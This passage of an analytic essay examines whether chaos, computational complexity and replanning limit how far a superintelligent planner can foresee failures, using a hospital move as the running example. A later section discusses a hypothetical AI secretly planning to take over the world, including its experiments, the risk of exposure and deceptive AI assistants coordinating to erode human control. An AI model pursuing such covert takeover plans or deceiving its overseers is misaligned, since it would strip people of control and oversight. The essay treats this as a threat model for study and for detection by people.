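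To show that a more useful reduction is possible in principle, they constructed a system in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits can be predicted with the shortcut if the letters are ignored. The example is artificial because the letters and digits never affect each other, but it shows that a plan's success can be reducible even when the plan contains an irreducible process.

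Coarse-graining can discard differences that have no effect on anything later, or differences that change the later details, possibly without limit, but never change the summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that a coarse rule can be simpler in kind than the original, as rule 128 is simpler than rule 146, only if it discards differences of the second kind. A planner who wants a simple model of a complicated hospital therefore has to leave out things that affect what happens over the weekend, and has to be right that they don't affect its success.

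According to Physical Review Focus' *Complexity is Elusive*, Goldenfeld concluded that computational irreducibility "is not the right way to measure complexity". For example, someone can accurately describe the temperature and pressure of a gas without knowing how any one molecule moves. Wolfram called the work a "nice, small paper" that was useful but not very surprising, and said the interesting issue was when such large-scale rules emerge. His assessment seems fair, because the experiment shows that some irreducible systems have predictable aspects but gives no general way to tell whether the aspect someone cares about is predictable.

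### Chaos and measurement

A planner can know the starting row of a cellular automaton exactly, but measurements of physical quantities such as position and temperature always have some error. In a chaotic system, that error grows exponentially. Imperfect knowledge of the starting conditions therefore limits prediction even when the calculation is easy.

Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified game of pinball in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of R = 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others. Two possible paths for the ball start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart. They meet a disk's curved surface at slightly different points, where the surface's angle differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles that difference, so the paths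 leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the next disk they are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart. Each collision therefore multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least five.

If the initial uncertainty is the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, it grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, after 12 collisions, reaching 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if two paths start an atom's width apart, one could strike the centre of a disk that the other misses. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better than the width of an atom, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

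More accurate measurement extends a forecast only slightly. A millionfold improvement adds log(1,000,000)/log(5), or about 8.6 collisions. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows useful predictions for about three collisions, and making it a million times more accurate would require precision to the width of an atom. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) finds the same pattern in a simple equation where each second's value is the square of the previous value, minus 1.9. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately delays the forecast's breakdown from 49 seconds to 74. The paper argues from such cases that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

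*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues more broadly that chaos limits how well a planner subject to the laws of physics can do some tasks, even with unlimited computing power, because chaos turns atomic uncertainty into large-scale uncertainty. Heninger and Johnson argue that this limit may not be far above human ability. They write that detailed weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. They accept that a planner can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when it can't predict individual events. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

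Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. A commenter replied that people already manipulate one another without being superintelligent. A swindler doesn't need to predict what a particular victim will think at a given moment, only that enough people will eventually send money.

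Critics of the argument from chaos say that it proves too much. The argument is that planning requires prediction, chaos is common, and chaotic systems are unpredictable, so a superintelligence can't plan very far. Every step applies equally to human beings, who have still moved hospitals and landed on the Moon. A defender can answer that people have already found most of the regularities in the world, and that what remains is mostly chaos. But that is a large empirical claim, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish it without also predicting that human science is nearly finished.

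This objection is effective against *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, which moves from short forecasts in chaotic equations to a low ceiling on planning in general. It does less damage to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some tasks have low ceilings and say that many others undoubtedly leave ample room above human ability. Heninger also explains how people can be good at pinball even though nobody can predict the ball for long. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, so it spends little time among the disks. (A planner can also stabilise some chaotic systems with small, repeated corrections.)

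### When success depends on the detail

The two arguments apply to a plan only if its success depends on the irreducible or chaotic part of the system. In the equation with the 74-second forecast, a plan that needs the value to be exactly 1.3 after five minutes is hopeless. But the value always stays between −2 and 2, so a plan that only needs it to stay below 3 will always work.

The same goes for the queue at lift 3. Suppose that 170 patients must go up in 12 hours and that no trip takes longer than four minutes, including loading and delays. The lift can then make at least 180 trips, so everyone arrives in time however the queue grows and shrinks. The planner doesn't need to predict the queue, but does need to be right about the four-minute limit. If the planner schedules 200 patients instead, the spare time is gone and the trips must average 3.6 minutes or less. Whether the last patient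 arrives before the deadline may then depend on the exact sequence of delays, which didn't matter with 170 patients.

Asking a less detailed question doesn't always help, because chaos can decide large events as well as small ones. A hospital that fixes the date of its move a year in advance can get only a probability of snow that day, even though whether it will snow is about as coarse a question as a planner could ask. Ohio State's patients took indoor routes, but if patients have to cross an open car park, no planner, however intelligent, can foresee that far ahead whether snow will stop the move.

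## The case that hardness results do not bind a clever planner

The theorems about planning apply to methods that must work for every plan anyone could write down. A planner has to deal only with its own plan, which it can usually influence. People who think we can learn little about superintelligence from complexity theory start from this difference.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the case most systematically in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Before attacking the argument from complexity, Gwern writes out the premises that its supporters tend to leave unstated:

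1. Most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that one very capable AI would change little. If the effects of many AIs simply add up, all of them together would change little too. Gwern accepts that the reasoning is valid but considers all five premises questionable or false.

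This argument is about how much an AI could achieve, which isn't quite the same as how much it could foresee. An agent can gain a great deal from being slightly better than its rivals and still overlook many ways its plans could fail.

### Real problems and worst cases

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. It is at least as hard as anything in NP, and the number of possible routes through 85,900 cities has about 386,500 digits. Gwern reports that researchers have nevertheless solved an instance of that size exactly. Exact solvers rule out many routes at once instead of comparing them one at a time. They take a large family of routes, such as all those that go straight from Oslo to Lima, and calculate a length that none of them can beat. If a solver has already found a route shorter than that length, it can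 discard the whole family.

By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. That is less than half a kilometre extra on a 1,000-kilometre journey. They knew this without knowing the shortest route because they had calculated a length that no route could be shorter than.

A footnote in Gwern's essay quotes later work by Rintanen on programs that translate a planning problem into a list of true-or-false conditions and look for a way to satisfy them all. One benchmark problem, AIRPORT, had 14,770 state variables, which allow up to about 10^4446 states. Rintanen's program proved that no plan of 65 time steps reaches the goal, and found one of 85 that does. The proof matters more for foresight than the plan does, because the same kind of proof could show that no sequence of 65 steps leads to a given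 failure. These problems come from planning competitions, where every step has a predictable result, which isn't true in a hospital. But they show that an astronomical number of states doesn't by itself prevent a computer from ruling out a failure.

Gwern lists several other ways around a hardness result. A program can make random choices, accept a small risk of a wrong answer, and rerun until that risk is smaller than the risk of a hardware fault. It can also specialise. For example, sorting programs run faster if they exploit the fact that most real lists are already partly in order.

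Complexity classes also ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty even if one, with better code and special chips, works a thousand times faster. That speed-up barely helps a planner that must go through every state, but a planner that checks only sets of six components can handle about three times as many components with it.

### Better rules of thumb

Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works.

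Chess shows how far slightly better heuristics can go, even without perfect play. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win about 94 percent of games between them, and therefore about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This calculation treats every game as won or lost, although many chess games are draws.

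Small differences in how often planners overlook problems add up over a long plan. Suppose a plan has 200 steps, and a single overlooked problem ruins it. A planner with an independent 1 percent chance of overlooking a problem at each step will succeed 13 percent of the time, but one with a 0.1 percent chance will succeed 82 percent of the time. Real plans survive most oversights, so the gap would usually be smaller.

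Some people also seem to foresee much more than others without doing vastly more work. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch by a given date. The best contestants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. But the contest supplied the questions, so it didn't test the ability to think of them, which a planner looking for failures also needs.

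### Hard problems and single instances

*10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, goes further than Gwern and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI. Even if no fast method works for every instance of a problem, someone may still solve the instance they care about by exploiting a regularity in it or accepting an approximate answer. They may also find a way to do without the answer.

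Strictly speaking, no single yes-or-no instance is hard, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" immediately gives the right answer. This doesn't help a planner who doesn't know which program is right.

Some single instances do seem out of reach. A spy who intercepts one well-encrypted message has only one instance to solve, and still can't read it. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 post on an investment firm's blog, uses cryptography to argue the opposite case, that hard problems would limit a superintelligence just as they limit people. A reply to *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some ciphers, but doubts that this would limit it much in practice. People have designed engines and microprocessors, even though trying designs at random would have taken far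 too long.

Cryptography is unusual because cryptographers try to make their problems hard. They choose keys at random and abandon a cipher when someone finds a regularity that helps to break it. Nobody designs a hospital move to be hard. Pebblebed also gives everyday examples of hard problems, but people have solved the first, the travelling salesman problem, for tens of thousands of cities.

Aaronson's view is more qualified than the remark about robots suggests. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, he writes that instances from real life often have symmetries or other structure that makes them easy. People also tend to abandon a line of thought long before it leads to a hard instance, usually without noticing. But he adds that asking for the best possible solution often leads us to the hard instances. This could happen to a planner who tries to fill every minute of the hospital's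 lift schedule. With no spare time left, whether the schedule works may depend on all its details at once.

### AlphaFold and the band gap

Commenters on the physicist's essay about band gaps disagreed about how much structure real problems have. One asked whether AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had already refuted the essay. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The commenter argued that the equations behind folding are also extremely complicated and that earlier approximations were inaccurate, but that a neural network trained on known structures did far better. According to Science News' *Has AlphaFold actually solved biology's protein-folding problem?*, AlphaFold made highly accurate predictions of the structures of 90 percent of the test proteins in a 2020 competition.

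The physicist replied that this shows only that protein folding could be predicted more accurately than people had thought, and that the same may not be true of a different problem. The physicist suspected that the earlier rules for folding, unlike the equation for electrons, were partly rules of thumb, which are easier to improve on. An accuracy of 90 percent is also well short of 99.9 percent.

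Another commenter pointed out that AlphaFold compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, so it might do worse on artificial proteins. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* makes a broader objection. Yudkowsky has argued that AlphaFold's success was predictable, because evolution could hardly have found so many working proteins if folding weren't fairly well behaved. The critique replies that evolution had billions of years and kept only a small, highly regular group of proteins, a "tractable island inside an intractable ocean", so success on these proteins doesn't show that the general problem is easy. This seems right, but the critique goes too far in claiming that a method specialised for natural proteins is guaranteed to fail on all others. A hardness theorem implies only that any such method will be slow or wrong on some of them.

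Progress since then partly supports each side. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Couteiral considers the recent improvements marginal even though investment has grown by orders of magnitude. For electrons, Microsoft's *Skala* describes a neural network that replaces the hand-made approximation in methods like LDA. Microsoft claims the network is as accurate as experiments, but only for the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, and only for the kinds of molecules in the training data. For a wider range of molecules, it claims the network matches the best of a slower class of methods with less computation. Machine learning can therefore improve on physicists' approximations even where they know the exact equation, but these results don't show that it can predict band gaps to within 1 percent.

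### A good route and a safe plan

A route that is 0.05 percent too long wastes about 0.05 percent of the fuel, so a good approximation is nearly as useful as the exact answer. But the harm from an overlooked failure doesn't depend on how many others the planner foresaw. Among the hospital's 200 components, there are 19,900 pairs that could go off plan together. A planner who has prepared for 99.9 percent of these pairs has still missed about 20, and one of those might delay a box of stationery or leave a patient without oxygen.

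If each component independently has a 1 percent chance of going off plan, both components in any particular pair will do so on one weekend in 10,000. At least one of the 20 missed pairs will then occur on about one weekend in 500, which many hospitals would accept. The risk is greater if a single event, such as a power cut, can cause several of the missed pairs, and greater still if somebody wants the move to fail, because they will look for the pairs the planner missed.

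Success is also easier to recognise in a route than in a plan. Anyone can measure a route, but nobody can tell that a plan has no failures just by looking at it. A planner can usually confirm a failure quickly once a search finds one, but if a heuristic search finds none, the plan may still have failures that the search missed. Ruling them out requires a proof that covers the possibilities the search never examined, like the one for the airport problem. Better heuristics would therefore help a superintelligence miss fewer failures, but it would still need such a proof to know that it had found them all.

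### Choosing a plan that is easy to check

Such proofs are much easier for some plans than for others, and the planner can choose a plan that is easier to prove things about. Similarly, in an online discussion of AlphaFold, one participant recalled arguing in 2008 only that a superintelligence could predict the folding of proteins it had chosen for their predictability.

Suppose the hospital's 200 components belong to ten wards, with 20 in each. Under the first plan, the wards depend on one another. If surgery runs late, maternity can't use the lift, and every ward needs the new pharmacy and the new drug-ordering system to work on the first night. To cut these dependencies, the planners give each ward its own two-day supply of medicines, paper drug charts and a time slot for the lift with a spare hour at the end.

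If nothing that happens in one ward can now affect another, a computer can check the wards separately. Each ward has 2^20 states, or about a million, so the ten wards have about 10.5 million in total. At a billion states a second, checking them all takes about a hundredth of a second, compared with about 5 × 10^43 years for the original plan. The search covers every combination of states within a ward, so it would find even a failure that needs particular conditions in all 20 components.

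A hospital can't cut every dependency, because all the wards share a power supply, for instance, and the same weather. The computer has to check each ward under every combination of the shared conditions:

| Shared components | Other components in each ward | States to check | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 10.5 million | a hundredth of a second |
| 10 | 19 | about 5.4 billion | 5 seconds |
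| 30 | 17 | about 1.4 × 10^15 | 16 days |
| 50 | 15 | about 3.7 × 10^20 | about 11,700 years |

All four versions of the plan have 200 components, so the difference comes entirely from how many of them the wards share. A hospital with 100 wards, ten shared components and 19 others in each ward would have 1,910 components, but checking its plan would take less than a minute.

Some failures happen only when several wards are in trouble at once, for example if the emergency team can help two wards but not three. To find these, the planner only has to know whether each of the ten wards is in trouble, which adds 2^10, or 1,024, combinations for each set of shared conditions.

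This is a good answer to the claim that a plan involving people, machines and weather can't be one of the easy kinds. A planner can often make it one by adding extra stock and spare time. Sometimes this requires too much of either. A competitor who accepts more risk may finish first, and some goals don't allow the parts of a plan to be separated. In a heart transplant, for example, two surgical teams and the transport between them have to coordinate their timing closely, because the heart survives only a few hours outside the body.

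### Stepping outside the model

Another commenter on the physicist's essay objected to hardness arguments in general. If someone proves that a task is intractable under a restricted model, the commenter argued, the AI only has to find a method that the model doesn't cover. In the physicist's password example, the AI could stop guessing and look for a bug in the system that checks the password. Attackers already get around mathematically sound ciphers this way. In a timing attack, for example, they measure how long a computer takes to process messages and use the differences to work out its secret key.

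Gwern makes a similar point using the US National Security Agency methods that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. The agency needed no breakthrough in mathematics to plant hardware in computers it had intercepted in the mail, tap fibre-optic cables and obtain keys through legal orders or theft.

The physicist answered that this kind of objection can protect any claim from criticism. Someone might say that an AI could kill everyone on Earth within a minute with a burst of gamma rays and, when a critic proves this impossible, reply that the AI is much cleverer than the critic and would think of something else. The complaint is fair because the possibility of some other method isn't evidence that one exists. But the original proof still rules out only the method it covers, just as a proof that nobody can guess a password doesn't rule out other ways into the account.

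The same objection applies to the planner's own proofs, which are also about a model. The planner may model the ten wards as independent, but if one pharmacist filled all ten medicine crates from the same mislabelled box, the wards share a component that the planner never listed.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a professor who used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy. His predictions were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected. He thought this was probably because the government had been less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. Calculating more carefully with his three factors would not have revealed this, because they didn't include the government's caution.

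An attacker needs to find only one thing the defenders left out, whereas a planner who wants to be certain of success must account for everything that matters. An AI that tried to take over the world would be in both positions. It could exploit any weakness people had overlooked, but it would also have to carry out a long plan in secret, which people could disrupt in ways it had not considered. The physicist gives the example of a janitor who notices how secretive a laboratory's work is and reports it.

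## The view that planners correct failures instead of foreseeing them

A planner who has overlooked a failure may still be able to fix it when it happens. People who hold the third position accept that foresight is limited, probably even for a superintelligence, but think that capable planners manage by observing and adjusting. On this view, state explosion and chaos mostly mean that a plan needs spare time, extra stock and people to keep watch, but it usually still works.

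A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay about chaos observed that people try to forecast the weather but also find ways to handle whatever weather comes. Some researchers in automated planning take the same view for practical reasons. *Handling Uncertainty by Interleaving Cost-Aware Classical Planning* observes that anticipating every possible outcome seems impractical, and proposes settling the remaining uncertainty by carrying out the plan and seeing what happens.

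### Open-loop and closed-loop plans

Suppose the hospital's insulin is due to leave the old pharmacy at 10:40 and go into the new refrigerator at 11:00. An open-loop plan fixes every step in advance, so the insulin goes in at 11:00 whether or not the refrigerator is cold. Under a closed-loop plan, a technician checks the refrigerator's temperature at 10:30 and, if it is above 8°C, leaves the insulin where it is and checks again twenty minutes later.

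A planner can write such responses in advance, which gives a branching plan, or make a new plan only when something unexpected happens, which is called replanning. With 200 yes-or-no observations, a complete branching plan could need up to 2^200 branches, so state explosion is as bad for it as for a list of failures. A replanner needs one initial plan and another after each surprise. If each of the 200 components has an independent 1 percent chance of going off plan, a replanner will make about three plans on an average weekend.

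This doesn't refute the hardness results, which apply even when a planner has to find only a first step that is guaranteed to lead to success. Replanning takes little computation because it drops that guarantee. The planner picks a step that will work if things go as expected and relies on repairing the damage if they don't.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, illustrates the idea. After a hard push it swings chaotically, and nobody can forecast its motion for long. But if a motor shakes the upper pivot up and down fast enough, both rods can stand upright and return to that position after a light knock. The pendulum's position next week is then easy to predict.

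The condition is simplest for a single rod of length l with a weight at the end. Gravity tips the rod over, while the shaking, averaged over a full cycle, pushes it back towards the vertical. The rod stays upright if a²ω² > 2gl, where a is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, ω is the shaking rate in radians per second and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 20-centimetre rod and a movement of 1 centimetre each way, about 32 shakes a second are enough.

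Nothing measures the pendulum, so the control is open-loop. The motor turns an unstable process into a stable one. Similarly, the hospital gives each ward a spare hour at the end of its lift slot that absorbs delays even if nobody is tracking them.

Whether correction works depends on how much an error grows before the correction arrives. A person balancing a broomstick on one palm has to watch it. Once a 1.2-metre broomstick starts to fall, its tilt roughly doubles every fifth of a second, which is about a person's reaction time, and with practice people can keep up. The tilt of an 18-centimetre pencil grows about sixfold in the same time, which is too fast for nearly everyone.

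Frequent observation can also replace precise measurement. Nobody can forecast the ball in Heninger's pinball game beyond about twelve collisions, but a player who could see it and reset its course to within a tenth of a millimetre after every third collision could steer it indefinitely. The player would still have to predict three collisions ahead, and if they lost sight of the ball, they would lose control within a few bounces. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued more generally that no agent can control more than it can predict. Correction shortens the period a planner has to foresee, but the planner still needs some foresight.

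Von Neumann was reportedly thinking of the weather, but nobody can yet control a snowstorm. A hospital that can neither predict nor prevent snow needs a plan that works even if it snows, such as using an indoor route or keeping the following weekend in reserve.

### How much correction helps

Suppose a plan contains 100 dangerous interactions that nobody foresaw, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of ruining the plan. The chance that none of them does so is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the planner can correct nine in ten of these failures in time, each interaction has only a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the plan, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. The numbers are made up, but they make it possible to compare correction with foresight:

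| Interactions removed in advance | No correction | Half of failures corrected | Nine in ten corrected | 99 in 100 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| Half | 61% | 78% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Correcting nine in ten failures is worth almost exactly as much as foreseeing nine in ten, so a planner can choose whichever is cheaper.

But correction only postpones the problem of growth. Suppose the dangerous interactions are pairs among 200 components, and the same share of pairs is dangerous in a plan with 400 components. The larger plan then has about 400 dangerous pairs, and correcting nine in ten gives only a 67 percent chance of success. To get back to 90 percent, the planner would have to correct about 39 in 40.

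The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If they share a cause, a weekend without any failures is more likely. For example, if only a power cut can set off the 100 interactions, and it has a 1 percent chance of happening, the plan succeeds at least 99 percent of the time without any correction. But a power cut would cause the failures together, and a team that fixes any single failure nine times in ten will fix ten at once only 35 percent of the time, even if it has enough people to work on all of them. The power cut may also knock out the lifts and telephones that the team needs. Adding a 5 percent chance of a power cut that nobody can recover from lowers the original chance of success from 90 to 86 percent, and even fixing every separate failure could not raise it above 95 percent.

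### A program that ignored uncertainty

In 2004, researchers held the first international competition for programs that plan under uncertainty. Most of the programs used the probabilities of different outcomes, but the winner, FF-Replan, ignored nearly all of this information. The program, described in *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), kept only the most likely result of each step and used a fast conventional planner called FF to find a sequence that would reach the goal if all those results occurred. It followed the sequence until a step had a different result, then planned again from the new state.

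A server simulated the world and reported the new state after every step. Each program had up to 30 attempts at each problem. In some problems the program had to stack blocks that might fall on the table, and in others it had to deliver boxes with vehicles that might end up in the wrong city. FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 attempts on 12 of these 14 problems. After dropping a block, a program needs an extra step or two but can still reach the goal.

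Yoon and colleagues also tested a later version that assumes the planner can choose which of a step's possible results will occur. This amounts to assuming perfect luck, yet the version outperformed the winner of the 2006 competition on that competition's problems. It did best in five of the nine types of problem and second best in the other four.

But FF-Replan sometimes took far more steps than necessary. On the block problems from 2006, it needed about 73 steps per successful attempt, while another planner that solved every problem needed 37. *POrTAL* (2025) describes the same kind of waste in a household robot looking for a cup. FF-Replan generally sends the robot to the desk first and, if the cup isn't there, back to the kitchen table, although the robot could have checked the table on its way. These results fit the claim that limited foresight affects a plan's efficiency more than whether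 it works.

FF-Replan did much worse when mistakes could be irreversible. In one problem, a car can take a route with spare tyres at some places or a route with none, and a flat tyre without a spare ends the journey. FF-Replan's car reached its destination in only 7 of 30 attempts. Another program succeeded in all 30, so the failures were avoidable. In another version, the driver can pay a penalty to call for a spare, and FF-Replan's car arrived every time.

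But reasoning about probabilities didn't always help. In a problem where putting down a block may set off an explosion that destroys the table, the two versions of FF-Replan succeeded 3 and 5 times out of 30, and all the other programs failed every time.

The competitions are therefore only moderate evidence for the third position. Yoon and colleagues write that most of the problems didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. In the tyre problems of 2006, where the optimistic version arrived more than 80 percent of the time, many routes needed no careful choice, and on others the program seems to have been lucky. Adding a little foresight also improved performance on the exploding blocks by a significant margin. In a prototype, Yoon and colleagues simulated each possible next step several times, with FF-Replan choosing the steps after it, and picked the one with the best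 average result.

### Dead ends

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems planners like FF-Replan fail on. The main cause of failure is a dead end, a state from which no sequence of steps leads to the goal. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their paper, gives three conditions under which simplifying away the uncertainty does harm. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which one it takes. There must also be a dead end that the planner can make less likely by choosing one step over another, when both could still lead to the goal.

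In a simple example, which Thiébaux and Little (2008) also wrote up as a test problem, someone is stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. If they call for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. If they climb down without it, they have a 40 percent chance of falling to their death. FF-Replan leaves out the fall because it is the less likely result. It then compares a one-step plan, climbing down, with a two-step plan, calling for help and using the ladder. It picks the shorter plan, and if the person falls to their death, replanning cannot correct the failure.

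The optimistic version makes the same choice. A third version, which penalizes unlikely results more heavily, chooses correctly. It gives a result with probability p a penalty of −ln p, so climbing down safely has a penalty of about 0.51, while calling for help and using the ladder have none because both are certain to work. But this version still chooses badly on many other problems.

The climber needs very little foresight to avoid the fall. It's enough to know that a fall is fairly likely and can't be undone, without listing every way to slip. Other dead ends are harder to foresee. A driver who turns onto the road without spare tyres may drive for hours before the choice matters. In general, establishing that a state is a dead end is as hard as planning itself.

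A replanner can still be guaranteed to reach its goal if there are no dead ends. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) describes a method that succeeds with probability 1 if every step always has some chance of working. Each new plan must preserve some of the progress made by earlier ones, even when nothing goes wrong. Otherwise, a robot that must drive to a table and pick up an object might, after each drive, adopt a plan that begins by driving somewhere else, and never pick up the object. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long success takes. If a step works one time in a thousand, the planner will need a thousand attempts on average, which could take longer than the weekend the hospital has.

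### Experiments and secret plans

The physicist who wrote about band gaps considers a secret attempt by an AI to take over the world, a case where correction has especially serious drawbacks. Some people had suggested that the AI wouldn't have to be able to compute such a plan in advance, because it could run experiments instead. The physicist replies that needing experiments has three disadvantages.

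Experiments slow the plan down. If every step worked at the first attempt, the plan might take days or weeks, but to run experiments the AI may have to set up a laboratory, hire people, invent a cover story and wait for results. The AI may also make mistakes, because it has to act on approximate answers, and experiments may not catch every error in time to prevent irreversible damage. Each experiment also gives people another chance to discover the plan and fight back. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, an AI that needed ten experiments would stay hidden 82 percent of the time, but one that needed fifty would do so only 36 percent of the time. The physicist therefore suggests that people should watch for such experiments.

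A patient planner with plenty of resources could handle some of these difficulties. It could wait for years, test each step on a small scale and keep several backup plans. It might not need to hide most of its work. An AI that already ran a company's laboratories, for example, could do many of its experiments openly. One commenter on the physicist's essay imagines a world where everybody relies on AI assistants as capable as the best human experts. If those assistants were deceptive and able to coordinate, people could lose control slowly, without a sudden attack.

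This is a reasonable reply, but accepting one of the drawbacks can make another worse. A slower plan gives people more time to notice it, while a faster one with many experiments at once involves more staff and equipment. People can also correct their own mistakes, so they may be able to stop a plan they never foresaw if they notice the damage and respond before the AI's next move. The hospital has a much easier task than the AI because it wants its staff to report every problem as soon as they see it.

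### Failures that are hard to correct

To correct a failure, a planner has to notice it, respond in time and still be able to reverse the damage. If the planner has an independent 80 percent chance of managing each of these, it corrects only about half of all failures, and the chance of success in the example with 100 interactions is 61 percent instead of 90. The dispute over the limits of foresight therefore matters mainly for steps that nobody can undo, failures that happen too fast and failures that nobody notices, and hardly at all for failures that planners can easily notice and repair. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, gives a partly similar list of the difficulties with replanning for a robotic rover: processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends.

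Planners can sometimes pay to make a step reversible. If the hospital keeps a few intensive-care beds staffed in the old building until Tuesday, it can move patients back when something goes wrong in the new unit on Sunday, even if nobody foresaw the problem. Some harms, such as a patient's death, still can't be reversed.

When a failure does harm quickly, a more intelligent planner saves only the time that people would have spent thinking. Suppose lift 3 stops with a patient inside. Somebody takes one minute to report it, the planners take five to decide what to do, and a technician takes twenty to get the lift moving. A planner that decides a thousand times faster reduces the total from 26 minutes to about 21. A ventilated patient whose oxygen has run out can't wait that long, so the nurse in the lift must already have a spare cylinder and a hand-pumped breathing bag. The hospital has to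 foresee that the nurse might need them, but it doesn't have to foresee which failure would make them necessary.

Failures that nobody notices are harder still. If the thermometer in the new pharmacy is stuck at 5°C, the technician can follow the closed-loop plan perfectly while the insulin spoils. Shani and Brafman (2011), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, study planners that have incomplete information and can act to gather more. Their method follows a plan for as long as it is safe, then replans. But someone still has to decide what to measure. The hospital could also check its patients' blood sugar. This might reveal bad insulin whether the cause was a stuck thermometer, a warm corridor or something nobody had listed, but only after some patients had received it.

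## Whether abstraction misses the failures that matter

Planners have to find some failures in advance because nobody could correct them in time. They can't list every state, so they need an abstraction, a simpler description that treats many states as one. A common worry is that it will leave out the one rare combination that leads to disaster. Model-checking researchers have studied this problem for more than forty years and can say fairly precisely when the worry is justified.

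A model checker needs a model, which gives the starting states and every step that can follow each state. It also needs a requirement, such as "no ventilated patient is ever without oxygen". In *Fighting State Space Explosion*, Pelánek describes the simplest method. The program keeps a list of states it has yet to explore and a list of all the states it has seen. It takes an unexplored state, works out every state that can come next, and adds any new ones to both lists. If it reaches a state that breaks the requirement, it reports the route there, known as a counterexample. If it runs out of states to explore without finding a violation, the requirement always holds in the model. For the hospital, the list of seen states could grow to 10^60 entries, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid storing it.

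### Storing a set of states as a diagram

A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions that represents a whole set of states. Suppose three patients need oxygen during the move, and a patient is in danger if the main supply has failed (M) and the spare cylinder is missing (S). At least one patient is in danger if

(M1 and S1) or (M2 and S2) or (M3 and S3).

The six components have 64 states, and the formula is true in 37 of them, but the diagram needs only six questions. The first is about M1. If the answer is yes, the next question is about S1, and another yes means danger. If either answer is no, patient 1 is safe and the next question is about M2. The questions about patient 2 are the same whichever answer made patient 1 safe.

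The order of the questions matters. A diagram that asks about all the main supplies before any of the cylinders has to keep track of which supplies have failed, because that determines which cylinders matter. For three patients it needs 14 questions, and the gap widens quickly:

| Patients | States | Questions, one patient at a time | Questions, all main supplies first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 14 |
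| 10 | about a million | 20 | 2,046 |
| 100 | about 1.6 × 10^60 | 200 | about 2.5 × 10^30 |

A model checker can search with these diagrams. It starts with the diagram for all the failure states, calculates the diagram for every state that can lead to one of them in one step, and combines the two. It repeats this until the diagram stops changing, then checks whether the plan's starting state is in it. In *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond* (1990), Burch and colleagues used diagrams to check a circuit design with more than 10^20 states. Checking them one at a time, at a billion states a second, would take over 3,000 years.

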